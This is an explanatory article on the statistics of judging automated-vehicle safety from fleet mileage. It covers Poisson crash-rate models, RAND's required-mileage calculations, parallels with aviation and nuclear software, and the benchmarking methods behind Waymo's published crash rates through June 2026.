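# Fleet mileage as evidence of automated-vehicle safety and of how often new conditions arise

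## What fleet mileage is and how a rate is read from it

Fleet mileage is the total distance that a company's automated vehicles have driven. Companies usually publish it with a count of those vehicles' crashes and cite the two together as evidence of safety. The total means little as evidence until someone divides a count of events by it and estimates how much chance could have affected the resulting rate.

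A fleet's record can help show how often the fleet crashes and how often it still meets something it has never met before. Neither rate can be inferred from the other, because a fleet could meet unfamiliar situations every week and handle all of them, or crash repeatedly at one familiar kind of junction. Most of the public argument concerns crashes, and the basic statistics are easiest to learn from crash rates.

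### Whose miles they are

Exposure is the amount of driving during which an event could have happened, here counted in miles. An operator can log its own vehicles' mileage directly, but human drivers' mileage is an estimate because nobody collects odometer readings from every private vehicle in the country. According to the *Glossary* (2025) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, analysts multiply the average daily traffic on each stretch of road by its length and the number of days in the year.

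Dividing collisions by miles driven matters most when a fleet is growing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, notes on its safety data page that more driving increases the number of collisions even while the rate falls.

A driverless mile is one the automated system drives with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calls these rider-only miles and had logged 271.3 million of them by the end of June 2026. A supervised mile is one the system drives while a human watches and can take over. Some supervised miles come from prototypes with a trained test driver behind the wheel, and others come from customers' cars with Level 2 assistance, which steers and controls speed but, according to NHTSA, requires the driver "to remain fully engaged" throughout. A crash-free record over supervised miles reflects both the system and the human, because the human may have prevented crashes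 the system would have had.

A crash rate also depends on where the miles were driven. The operating domain is the set of roads, places, weather and speeds in which a system is designed to drive. Waymo's published crash comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, in cities that get no appreciable snow. Its rates therefore describe driving on snowless city streets, however many miles go into them.

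### How bad a crash was

"Crash" covers everything from a scratched bumper to a death. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the rule under which US companies report automated-vehicle crashes, defines one as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. That is a low threshold. National statistics on human drivers start higher up, with crashes that reached a police report, and NHTSA sorts those into three levels of severity:

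- A property-damage-only crash injures nobody.
- An injury crash kills nobody but leaves at least one person with a reported injury, which may be no more than a complaint of pain.
- A fatal crash leads to at least one death within 30 days.

The middle level is very wide, so researchers often separate out serious injuries. The national definition of a serious injury, as the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) gives it, includes broken limbs, crush injuries and cuts deep enough to expose muscle. Waymo reports a category of "serious injury or worse", which includes deaths because a fleet whose rare bad crashes killed people outright would look excellent on a count of serious injuries alone. Waymo also counts crashes in which an air bag deployed, which indicates force without relying on anyone's judgment of an injury.

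A fleet must drive far more miles to estimate its rate of fatal crashes than its rate of minor ones, because fatal crashes are much rarer. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) lists 36,297 fatal crashes, about 1.68 million injury crashes and about 4.47 million with property damage only. For every fatal crash, there were roughly 46 injury crashes and 123 that only damaged property.

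### The human rates, for scale

The table gives the latest official US figures. Its two crash rates are NHTSA's 2024 crash counts divided by the 3.294 trillion miles Americans drove that year.

| Event | Period | Rate per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 2024 | 1.19 |
| Deaths | 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 |
| Deaths | January–June 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 |
| People injured | 2024 | 74 |
| Injury crashes | 2024 | 51 |
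| All police-reported crashes | 2024 | 188 |

Equivalently, human drivers go about 530,000 miles between police-reported crashes and about 90 million miles between deaths. Crashes per mile is more reliable for comparisons than miles between crashes, which distorts them. Waymo's page borrows an example from a published checklist of research practices. One system goes 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25 percent fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark, and the second has 50 percent fewer.

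The death rate for human driving varies by year, state and season. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.08 in 2014, 1.38 in 2021 and 1.10 in 2025. In 2025 it ranged from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. The rate was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters of 2025 and 1.15 in each of the last two, so the newest figure, 1.02 in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (November 2026), is best compared with the 1.05 of early 2025 rather than the full-year 1.10.

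### The constant-rate model

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock that much of the later literature responds to, estimates a crash rate by dividing the number of events by the number of miles. Working out how far that estimate might be from the true rate is harder, and requires a model of how crashes arise.

The usual model is the simplest available. Every mile carries the same small chance of a crash, written λ (lambda), and what happens in one mile has no bearing on any other. The chance of getting through a single mile safely is then 1 − λ. The chance of getting through n miles safely is that number multiplied by itself n times, (1 − λ)ⁿ, which for a small λ is almost exactly e^(−λn), where e is the constant 2.718. The same reasoning extends to any number of crashes, and the result is the Poisson distribution:

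P(k events in n miles) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

Here λn is the expected number of events, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1).

Suppose a fleet's true rate is 2 crashes per million miles, close to the human rate for police-reported crashes, and it drives 1 million miles. Then λn = 2, and the formula gives these chances:

| Crashes in 1 million miles | Probability |
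|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% |
| 1 | 27.1% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 18.0% |
| 4 | 9.0% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% |

Although all such fleets would be equally safe, about one in seven would finish with no crashes and about one in nineteen would finish with five or more.

Real records at this scale are just as imprecise. Kalra and Paddock cite Google's early test fleet (the project that became Waymo), which drove about 1.3 million supervised miles from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. That is 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, about three times the 2024 human rate of 0.51. But under the Poisson formula, two events are compatible with any true rate from about 0.2 to 5.6 per million, at the 95 percent confidence level explained below, so the fleet could have been much better or much worse than human drivers. An outside study of the same fleet also found too few miles to draw conclusions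 about injuries or deaths.

### The same observed rate, two different claims

A fleet that has driven 1 million miles without a crash has an observed crash rate of zero, and so does a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without one.

If each fleet's true rate were 2 crashes per million miles, the smaller fleet would still have had a 13.5 percent chance of recording none, so its clean record would not be surprising. The larger fleet would have been expected to have about 200 crashes, and its chance of having none would have been about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷.

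The same reasoning gives each fleet a ceiling, which is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance. It is very nearly 3 divided by the number of miles. For the smaller fleet that is 3 crashes per million miles, or 300 per 100 million. This is worse than the human figure of 188, so the fleet's perfect record does not show that it crashes less often than people do. The larger fleet's ceiling is 3 per 100 million, far below the human rates for crashes and injuries. It is still above the human death rate of about 1.1, so 100 million miles without a crash would not show that the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing this would take 275 million failure-free miles.

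### Confidence, power and prior confidence

The 5 percent in that calculation corresponds to a confidence level of 95 percent. This means that if the whole trial were repeated many times, bounds calculated this way would be correct in at least 95 percent of the runs. The calculation does not show that this particular fleet has a 95 percent probability of being below the ceiling.

Requiring high confidence reduces the risk of declaring a fleet better than human drivers when it isn't. The opposite mistake is failing to notice that a fleet really is better, which Kalra and Paddock also regard as serious because it could delay a technology that would save lives. Statistical power is the probability that a trial of a given size will detect a real difference of a given size. For example, a fleet might have a true rate of 1 crash per million miles, half the human crash rate of 2 used as a benchmark.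 After 1 million miles, even a record of no crashes would not show the fleet's advantage at 95 percent confidence, so the power is zero. After 5 million miles, four or fewer crashes would show it, and the chance of such a record is 44 percent. After 10 million miles, the limit is twelve crashes and the power is 79 percent. The enormous mileage of human drivers does little to raise the power because, as Waymo explains, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller of the two records.

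Prior confidence is the probability someone assigns to a safety claim before the miles in question are driven. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that it might come from simulation, or from checks on the simpler safety subsystems that stop a vehicle when something goes wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability with new evidence, then combines prior confidence with the driving record.

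Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet's true rate must be either 0.5 or 2 crashes per million miles, and it drives 1 million miles without a crash. That outcome has a 61 percent chance at the lower rate and a 13.5 percent chance at the higher one. An assessor who began with 50 percent confidence in the lower rate should end at 82 percent, and one who began at 10 percent should end at 33 percent. The final figure is a probability that the claim is true, unlike a confidence level. Zhao and colleagues warn that the two notions have "radically different meanings" although people call both of them confidence. The final figure also depends on the assessor's starting confidence, and can depend on it heavily when there are few crashes or none.

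### What the model takes for granted

All of these calculations assume that the rate is constant and that the miles are independent. A constant rate means that a mile at 3 a.m. in the rain carries the same chance of a crash as a mile on a dry Sunday morning, or at least that the mix of miles stays the same throughout. Independence means that one crash does not make another more or less likely. A single software fault that struck many vehicles on the same day would violate this assumption. Zhao and colleagues state both conditions and add that the model strictly describes a finished version of a vehicle in an unchanging environment, whereas developers typically update their vehicles during testing. They still consider the model an acceptable approximation in many practical cases.

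The recording must also be complete, because a missing crash lowers the rate just as a safer vehicle would. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that about 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Reporting rules for companies also differ by type of system. Under NHTSA's order, a company must report a crash within five days if its automated driving system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, set off an air bag or led to a tow. Lesser crashes with more than $1,000 of expected damage go into a monthly report, along with some below that amount. For Level 2 systems, a tow alone does not trigger a report, and lesser crashes require no monthly report. Raw counts of reported crashes therefore cover different sets of crashes for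 the two kinds of system.

The last assumption is that future driving will resemble past driving. People nearly always cite a rate to make a claim about future driving, but the rate is calculated only from miles already driven.

### Counting what is new

That assumption raises the question of how often new conditions arise. Answering it requires sorting the situations a fleet meets into condition types, such as a cyclist riding against traffic or a signal with no power. The novelty rate is how often, per mile or per recorded event, the fleet meets a type absent from its record. If the latest million miles produce 5,000 recorded events and 20 of them belong to types never recorded before, the novelty rate is 20 per million miles, or 0.4 percent of events. A finer sorting scheme will generally produce a higher rate from the same driving, so the rate can't be interpreted without knowing the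 scheme.

Unfamiliar conditions can be identified without crash data. Waymo's vehicles can request information from a human agent in "challenging or uncommon situations", and a log of these requests could reveal even those that led to no injuries. The total probability of all the types of condition not yet seen, which statisticians call the missing mass, is harder to estimate because those types don't appear in the log.

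## How many miles it takes to demonstrate a low crash rate

By 2016, developers of automated vehicles were already citing test driving in congressional hearings as evidence of safety, although Google's whole test fleet was 55 cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would make that evidence convincing. Their answers range from 1.6 million to 215 billion miles, depending on how rare the type of crash is and what a company wants to show about it.

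### A record without a death

The least demanding case is a fleet with a perfect record. In the constant-rate model, with λ now standing for the chance of a death per mile, its probability is (1 − λ)ⁿ. Engineers call 1 − λ the reliability, R. To claim a reliability of at least R at confidence level C, a company must drive until a fleet with a reliability of exactly R would have only a 1 − C chance of a clean record:

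Rⁿ = 1 − C

Taking the logarithm of both sides and rearranging gives the number of miles:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To set R, Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 death rate for human driving, 1.09 per 100 million miles, so λ is 0.0000000109 and ln(R) is almost exactly −0.0000000109. At 95 percent confidence, ln(1 − C) is ln(0.05), or −2.996. Dividing ln(1 − C) by ln(R) gives 275 million miles.

Because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(R) is about −λ, the required mileage is always about 3/λ. This is the formula for the ceiling on the rate, 3 divided by the miles, solved for miles. Statisticians call it the rule of three. The required mileage is 3.9 million miles for a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million for a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

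The distance needed to demonstrate a low death rate rises to about 420 million miles at 99 percent confidence and drops to 64 million at 50 percent. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent for individual components. If that standard were applied to a whole fleet, a system exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass half the time.

Even a fleet with half the human death rate could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. It would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22 percent chance of having none.

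### Measuring the rate, and beating human drivers

Since real fleets have crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate to within 20 percent. When the expected number of events is above about 30, the Poisson distribution is close to a bell curve whose standard deviation is the square root of the count. If a fleet has x deaths, the 95 percent margin of error is therefore about 1.96 × √x deaths, or 1.96/√x as a share of x. For this share to be 0.2, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or 96. At the human rate, a fleet would have 96 deaths in 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin to 10 percent would quadruple both numbers, to 384 deaths and 35 billion miles.

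A regulator may care less about the exact rate than about whether it is lower than the human one. Write H for the human rate and λ_f for the fleet's true rate. The formula for the miles is then:

n = λ_f × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ_f))²

The 1.645 comes from requiring 95 percent confidence that the fleet is better, and the 0.842 from requiring 80 percent power. If the fleet's death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, λ_f is 0.872 per 100 million miles and n is 11.3 billion miles. Leaving out the 0.842 reduces n to 5 billion miles, but a trial of that length would detect the improvement only half the time.

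The results for all three kinds of event are these:

| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

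The injury column understates the miles needed because it counts injured people. The formulas assume independent events, and injuries in the same crash are not independent. Counting injury crashes avoids this problem, but there are fewer of them per mile. At 2024 rates (74 injured people and 51 injury crashes per 100 million miles), counting crashes instead of people raises the distance needed to show a 20 percent improvement from 167 million miles to 243 million. The correction for deaths is small because most fatal crashes kill one person.

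Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as fixed and exactly known, though they say it is neither. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. This decline increased the distance a fleet must drive, since 173 million miles without a death would have been enough against the 1994 rate. Counting unreported crashes has the opposite effect. One estimate they cite would double the human crash rate to 382 per 100 million miles, which would halve the distance a fleet must drive to show that it matches that rate. Allowing for uncertainty in the benchmark requires a test that compares two estimated rates, which takes still more miles.

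A weaker standard would take fewer miles to meet. Kalra and Paddock mention requiring only that automated vehicles be no more than slightly worse than human drivers, in the expectation that they are really better. They don't work out an example, but their formula can be used to calculate one. If the fleet's true death rate is 20 percent below the human rate, showing only that it is less than 10 percent above the human rate would take about 5 billion miles, instead of the 11.3 billion needed under the stricter standard.

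### Why a small improvement takes so many miles

The formula is easier to interpret with the improvement written as a fraction A, so that λ_f = (1 − A) × H. For deaths it then becomes:

n = 567 million miles × (1 − A) / A²

The required mileage depends mostly on the A² in the denominator. Halving the improvement halves the gap between the number of deaths expected from the fleet and the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. That gap grows in proportion to the miles driven, while the chance variation in the count grows with their square root, so demonstrating half the improvement takes roughly four times the distance. The 1 − A in the numerator lowers the mileage needed for fleets that are much safer than people, because a fleet with few deaths also has little variation in its count.

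| True reduction in death rate | Miles needed, by the formula | Average number of deaths in the fleet's crashes over that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 2,230 |
| 10% | 51 billion | 500 |
| 20% | 11.3 billion | 99 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 6 |
| 80% | 177 million | 0.4 |

Kalra and Paddock call the mileage needed to demonstrate a 5 percent improvement "almost ludicrous". The mileage for an 80 percent improvement is low enough to deserve just as much suspicion.

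### When a fleet has too few deaths for the formula

A fleet can't show that its death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles by driving only 177 million miles. Even with no deaths, it would need 275 million miles, according to the failure-free calculation. Human drivers would average 1.93 deaths over 177 million miles and would have a 14 percent chance of none. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would therefore not meet the 5 percent standard, so the trial's power is zero rather than the 80 percent that the formula gives.

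The error comes from using a bell curve to approximate the number of deaths. Kalra and Paddock state that the approximation suits cases with more than 30 expected events, and recommend exact intervals below that. With an improvement of 80 percent, the fleet would average 0.4 deaths, and a bell curve centred on 0.4 extends well below zero, which is impossible for a count of deaths. The formula also estimates chance variation only from the fleet's own small count, ignoring the larger variation in the number of deaths a fleet at the human rate might have had.

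An exact test uses the Poisson probabilities directly. For each number of deaths, it finds the distance at which a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5 percent chance of having that many or fewer. It then finds how likely the safer fleet is to have no more than that many deaths over that distance.

| Miles | Most deaths allowed | Chance that a fleet with an 80% lower death rate passes |
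|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 0 | 55% |
| 435 million | 1 | 75% |
| 578 million | 2 | 87% |

So the shortest trial with at least 80 percent power is about 578 million miles, more than three times what the formula gives. In that distance, a fleet with the human death rate would average 6.3 deaths and have a 5 percent chance of two or fewer. The safer fleet would average 1.26. The power exceeds 80 percent because the limit rises only in whole deaths. Between 435 million and 578 million miles, the limit stays at one death while the safer fleet's expected deaths increase, so its chance of passing falls from 75 percent to 64 percent. At 578 million miles the limit rises to two, and the chance jumps to 87 percent.

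The approximation is more accurate for smaller improvements. An exact test requires about 1.8 billion miles instead of 1.1 billion for a 50 percent improvement, and roughly 13 billion instead of 11 billion for a 20 percent improvement. The study's best-known figures are therefore a little low, but its conclusion about small improvements is unaffected. Waymo uses an exact Poisson method for the intervals around its crash rates, which is the right choice for a fleet with few serious crashes.

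Large improvements are much easier to detect in more common events. By the exact test, a fleet with 80 percent fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers could show some advantage in about 3.3 million miles, and one with 80 percent fewer injury crashes could do so in about 12 million. When the RAND report came out, the trade magazine Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock as saying that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. That is clearly right for deaths, but it is too sweeping for crashes of all kinds if a fleet is far safer than human drivers, though nobody in 2016 could have known whether any fleet would be.

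### The same problem in aircraft and nuclear plants

Engineers had met this difficulty in aircraft software more than twenty years earlier. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They point out that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate at 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation for a single copy of the software.

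They reached their own result through Bayes' theorem. Suppose an assessor begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every possible rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of lasting another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours of operation without failure therefore justify only even odds of another thousand, and even odds of a billion more require a billion hours of evidence.

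An assessor who has good reasons for confidence before testing can claim more, but nearly all of the added confidence comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours, the assessor must have put the chance at about 46 percent before the test, so the 1,000 hours added only about four percentage points. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) later applied the same kind of reasoning to the RAND figures.

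Butler and Finelli at NASA calculated the testing time directly in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also published in 1993. They took a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which implies an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing ten thousand copies at once would take 114 years, and they judged that such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

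Both papers consider ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. The improvement slows, however, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and later repairs remove faults that cause failures less and less often. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

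Separate teams could also write three versions of the program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, then two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But separately written versions may not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Proving that joint failures are rare enough in a particular system would take as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system.

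British nuclear regulators' guidelines, by contrast, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times a plant called on it, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Requirements nevertheless became stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the Sizewell B reactor's protection system had needed a failure probability of one in 10 million per demand, and that a newer design for Britain, the UK EPR, called for one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini still considered their original message valid, but objected to readers who had taken it to set one numerical limit for every system. The limit depends on how much operation it is practical to observe.

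At an average of 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the rate in the aircraft requirement. The comparison is loose because the aircraft figure applies to failures of a single system, while the road figure includes deaths from every cause. Butler and Finelli start the "ultrareliable" range, which they consider impractical to test, at one failure per 10 million hours. The human death rate is just above that threshold, but a fleet with an 80 percent lower rate would be below it. Such a fleet can still be tested because thousands of nearly identical cars can accumulate hours at once.

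### From 100 test cars to 4 million miles a week

Kalra and Paddock converted their mileages into years by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which comes to 21.9 million miles a year. No known fleet had that many cars at the time, but this assumption is now the most outdated part of the study.

In March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported that its driverless fleet was covering over 4 million miles a week. Its published totals are consistent with roughly that pace, rising from just over 220 million miles at the end of March, as Waymo (2026) reported in June, to 271.3 million at the end of June. The table below applies a steady 4 million miles a week to some of the requirements.

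| What the fleet must show | Miles | With 100 test cars | At 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer reported crashes | 65 million | 3 years | 4 months |
| 20% fewer reported injuries | 161 million | 7.3 years | 9 months |
| Death rate no higher than human, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| 80% lower death rate, exact test | 578 million | 26 years | 2.8 years |
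| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| 20% lower death rate | 11.3 billion | 518 years | 54 years |

Crash and injury rates, once difficult to assess statistically, have thus become manageable. Death rates remain hard to assess unless the fleet is much safer than human drivers. At the end of June, Waymo's total was just short of the 275 million miles required with no deaths, and a single death raises the requirement to 435 million.

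Fleets are still growing. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* put Waymo's fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and cited a report by the news site Semafor that the company plans to have five times as many by the end of 2027. At 20 million miles a week, showing a death rate 20 percent lower than human drivers' would take about eleven years. By then the cars, the software and the human rate would probably all have changed.

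### Proof before release and proof in service

In their RAND study, Kalra and Paddock asked whether test-driving could prove a vehicle safe before the public was allowed to use it. Waymo drives 4 million miles a week because it already carries the public, so the growth of fleets like Waymo's does not refute the study.

Safety engineers argued over this point on a mailing list in December 2025. In the exchange, reproduced by Chambers (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Derek Jones accepted the arithmetic behind the 8.8 billion miles but called the 400-year estimate "just silly". Jones asked why anyone would assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years.

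Lorenzo Strigini, who had co-written the 1993 paper, replied that 100 test cars is a reasonable assumption for someone deciding whether to allow mass operation. Judging a vehicle that has already been in mass operation for some time is a different question. He drew a comparison with aviation, where regulators can see from the records that most large airliners have had low accident rates. But when they certify a new type, they have to decide whether it will also have a low rate or be one of the few that kill many passengers before anyone finds the design fault.

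I think the distinction holds, and the mileage figures show what it costs to wait for proof in service.

Human drivers would average about 124 deaths over the 11.3 billion miles needed to demonstrate a death rate 20 percent below theirs. A fleet with that lower rate would average 99 deaths, about 25 fewer, while a fleet 20 percent worse than human drivers would average 148, about 25 more. Nobody can be sure at the start whether the fleet is safer than human drivers. Strigini noted that another RAND report still favoured early adoption, to reach a safer future sooner, and that this raises ethical questions about moving risk between present and future road users.

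As a compromise, Kalra and Paddock proposed limited pilot studies, together with regulations that officials review and revise as evidence comes in. Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and says it judges readiness for the road by other methods, which it sets out in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.

Proof in service has weaknesses of its own. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message in the same discussion, called the RAND study "a dated paper" and listed five threats to any conclusion that vehicles are acceptably safe because of such a calculation:

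- Every software update potentially invalidates earlier experience.
- So does every change in the environment where the vehicles operate.
- The human crash rate varies with many factors and is hard to pin down.
- Companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, for instance by comparing their own low-risk driving with an average that includes high-risk driving.
- A good overall rate can hide concentrations of risk, such as negligent driving or a transfer of risk from one group of people to another.

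These objections weaken a company's claim to have passed a mileage threshold more than they weaken the RAND study. A fleet that has driven too few miles to prove its safety under constant conditions has certainly driven too few when the software and the streets keep changing. Strigini similarly conceded that the assumption of constant conditions is normally wrong, but argued that a best-case calculation still exposes overoptimistic claims.

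Testing the death rate separately for each group of road users could help address Koopman's point about hidden risk, but it would take many more miles. For a group that accounts for a tenth of all deaths, the rule of three requires ten times the distance, or 2.75 billion miles without a death in that group.

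## Comparing driverless crash records with human drivers

Waymo has driven far enough to measure its rate of injury crashes fairly precisely, but judging whether that rate is low requires a comparable human rate. Calculating the human rate takes several corrections, some of which change the comparison a good deal. Nearly all of this work concerns Waymo, because other operators don't publish their driverless mileage and regulators don't require them to. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a December 2025 paper by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo staff, notes that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes but not miles.

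### From crash reports to a percentage

The analysis starts with the crashes that Waymo reports under NHTSA's order. Waymo's analysts keep those in which a driverless car was in traffic and took part in the impact, regardless of fault. They drop crashes in which nothing hit the Waymo and crashes into a legally parked Waymo, since police records don't count such vehicles as crashed either. They sort the remaining crashes by outcome. Injury crashes include those that hurt only people outside the Waymo, and airbag crashes include those in which only another vehicle's airbag deployed. For a crash to count as "serious injury or worse", a police report must list an incapacitating injury or a death. If no police report has arrived by publication, Waymo marks the crash as "unknown", so a recent count may rise.

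The analysts calculate Waymo's rates by dividing each crash count by driverless miles. For the human rates, they use state police records and official traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and include only passenger vehicles.

The last step is an interval for the difference. Say the fleet has x crashes in n miles and human drivers have y crashes in m miles. If the fleet's true rate is r times the human rate, the chance that any one crash in the combined record belongs to the fleet is:

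p = rn / (rn + m)

Analysts find the range of p that is compatible with x crashes out of x + y, and solve for r:

r = (p / (1 − p)) × (m / n)

The reduction is 1 − r. As with statistical power, the smaller record matters most, so the width of the interval depends almost entirely on x. For example, an earlier Waymo record had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71 percent below the human rate. With that record, the interval would hardly change for any human record above 100 million miles, and the difference would still be significant with a human record of 10 million miles.

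### Counting vehicles instead of crashes

Suppose two human drivers each go 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but the rate of crashed vehicles is 1 per 100 miles. If a driverless car goes 100 miles and collides with someone outside its fleet, its rate is 1 crash per 100 miles. An analyst who compared this with the human figure of 0.5 would conclude that the driverless car crashes twice as often, although it did as well as each human driver.

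Official summaries usually count crashes, which makes it easy to compare a fleet with the wrong human rate. Waymo cites national figures for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. RAND based its mileage thresholds for ordinary crashes on the rate of crashes, so they overstate how far a fleet must drive to show an advantage. For the same reason, Google's early test fleet compares less badly with human drivers than the threefold difference in injury-crash rates suggests.

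### Unreported crashes, busy streets and freeways

NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. This gives a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82 percent lower. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74 percent lower. The 32 percent is a national estimate and may not fit every city. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbag crashes or serious injuries, although human drivers probably under-report some of those too.

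Crash rates also vary within a city. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their city-wide rate is 2.8. If a taxi fleet does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8, which is what human drivers would average on the fleet's mix of streets. Waymo added this kind of adjustment in October 2024, according to the release notes for its data (Waymo, 2025). In San Francisco, Waymo's early testing took place in areas with below-average crash rates, but Scanlon and colleagues report that after the commercial launch, the benchmark for the fleet's mix of streets was more than 30 percent above the county average.

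The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark may be too low for a fleet that often operates during those hours.

Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven few miles on them. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times as high on the state's most dangerous class of highway as on its Turnpike. Including freeway driving in only the human figure would probably lower the human crash rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

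### The RAVE checklist

Researchers have tried to agree on rules for these choices. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. It grew out of a meeting in Washington in January 2024, and its authors came from Waymo, its rival Cruise, the self-driving truck company Torc, several insurers and insurance-funded institutes, and universities.

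Five of the recommendations concern validity. Researchers should match the crash definitions and driving conditions for human and automated driving, prefer outcomes they can measure directly, and state the uncertainty. Where they can't remove a bias, they should test how much it matters or err towards underestimating the automated system's safety. Another five concern transparency. Researchers should describe the data, the fleet and the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat the study. The rest concern interpretation. One is that researchers should not infer the rate of severe crashes from the rate of minor ones, because the two kinds of crash often have different causes.

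The checklist has since helped start work on an international standard. It is useful for catching errors like the one in the two-car example, but a study can follow every recommendation and still use a benchmark that a particular reader doesn't care about.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

The newest release as of late November 2026, which Waymo announced on 24 September, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June. The rates below are per million miles.

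| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human | Reduction | Serious or worse, Waymo | Serious or worse, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0.00 | 0.17 |
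| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.01 | 0.21 |

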